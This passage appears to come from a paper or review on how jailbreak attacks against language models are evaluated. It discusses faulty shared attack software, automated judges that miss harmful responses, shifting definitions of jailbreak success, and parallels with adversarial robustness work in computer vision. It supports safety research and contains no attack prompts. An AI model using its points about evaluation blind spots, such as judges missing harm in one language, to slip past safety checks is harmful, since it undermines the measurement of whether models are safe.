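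A shared standard could also introduce the same error into every study. *AdversariaLLM* identified faults in widely used attack software that had lowered measured success rates, and studies that share a fault can agree and all be wrong. A fixed standard may also preserve an outdated definition of harm, since Beyer and colleagues observe that definitions of a successful jailbreak have become stricter and more precise. Still, a fault in shared software is easier to find and correct than separate faults in dozens of private scripts, and researchers who saved their outputs can re-score them after a correction. Using a reference set-up alongside at least one independent judge keeps results comparable without making every study depend on the same code.

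Beyer and colleagues also consider the argument that fields progress despite noisy measurements. Image generation, for example, improved rapidly even though researchers criticised its standard metrics as biased and inconsistent with human perception. The argument is convincing for large effects, since an attack that raises the ASR from 5% to 80% is probably a real advance even if the judge is mediocre.

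This argument is less convincing for small differences and for claims that a model is safe. People can see whether a generated image looks better more easily than they can see that a judge has missed a rare harmful response. Random errors tend to average out over many studies, but the errors of a judge that always misses harm in one language do not. Beyer and colleagues give a less encouraging precedent from computer vision, where a decade of work on protecting image classifiers from deliberately altered inputs has made little progress. They attribute this partly to faulty evaluations, which often obscured which defences worked.
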